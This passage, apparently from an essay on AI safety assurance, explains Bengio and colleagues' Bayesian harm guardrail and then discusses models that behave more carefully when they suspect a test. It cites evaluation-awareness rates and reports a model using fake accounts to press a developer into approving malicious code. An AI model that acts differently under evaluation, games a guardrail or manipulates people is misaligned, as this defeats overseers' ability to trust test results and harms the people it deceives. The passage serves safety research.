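Under the true theory, the reciprocal of that theory's updated probability never rises in expectation. A standard inequality for such quantities then implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the updated probability of the true theory never falls below δ × P(i*). Since δ × P(i*) is more than a, and the total in the rule is at most 1, the true theory then always stays in the set. The bound follows by the same argument that justified the supremum over mixes.

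The result does not require independent data, so it applies when the agent's own actions affect what it observes. It also covers the earlier example of two worlds that are identical in calm periods but differ in a crisis. The theories describing these worlds both stay in the set if they start out plausible enough, so the guardrail blocks any action that would be too dangerous in either world.

The conditions are demanding, however. The true theory must be on a countable list and have a positive prior, and the developer has to choose the value of a without knowing that prior. The guardrail must also compute the updated probabilities exactly. Nobody can currently do this for a language model acting in the real world. Bengio and colleagues list this computation among the open problems, along with the risk that an agent learns to exploit errors in a neural network that approximates it.

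One test of the guardrail used a game in which an agent chooses among ten options up to 25 times, and a reward above a threshold causes an explosion. There are 1,024 theories, all equally likely at the start, so 95% confidence requires the parameter *a* to be below 0.05 / 1,024, or about 0.00005. When *a* was close to zero, the guardrail prevented most explosions but rejected almost every action. Intermediate values of *a* gave results similar to averaging over the theories. The threshold for blocking an action also has to be low, because small risks accumulate. A 10% chance of harm per action becomes about a 93% chance of harm over 25 actions.

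Records of harm can be wrong too. One theory might predict when harm occurs, and another might predict when someone records it. No data can distinguish the two theories as long as the records are accurate. Bengio and colleagues point out that if *a* is small enough, both theories stay in the set until the first inaccurate record. If tampering with the records is harm under the true theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper.

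### Models that suspect a test

Reweighting assumes that a system fails equally often on the same kind of case in testing and in use. This is usually reasonable for an image classifier, because nothing in a photograph reveals why someone supplied it. But a language model may notice that a situation looks artificial. If it then behaves more carefully, testing underestimates its failure rate on every kind of case, and no choice of weights can correct this.

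Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, published in late 2026, reports measurements of evaluation awareness. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that the company acknowledges this awareness affects how confident anyone can be in the model's safety. In 43% of automated audits, a judge found that internal signs of test awareness were connected to a specific choice by the model, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on behaviour.

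Suspicion of being tested does not alone show that a model would behave differently in use, because the model could still follow Anthropic's instruction to act the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested. Anthropic's assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, described the behavioural effects so far as "only modest". But Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that awareness of being tested may be more common than the company believes.

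Test results may not settle whether the method covers agents and language models. In one evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the cause was better training or awareness of the test. Both explanations fit the test results but imply different behaviour in use.

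If a developer can measure suspicion reliably, one remedy is to treat the cases where the model suspects a test as a separate group. Suppose the first assistant suspects a test in 43% of its test cases and never in use. In the worst case, all the observed failures came from the other 57%, so its failure rate in use would be 0.48% / 0.57 ≈ 0.84%, still within the 1.5% tolerance. If it suspected a test in 95% of cases, the same calculation would give 9.6%. The developer could replace these worst-case figures with the failure rate observed in the unsuspecting group, but would still have to assume that the assistant behaves the same in use as in tests it doesn't suspect. If it suspected a test every time, there would be no unsuspecting cases to reweight, and its failure rate in use could be anything up to 100%.
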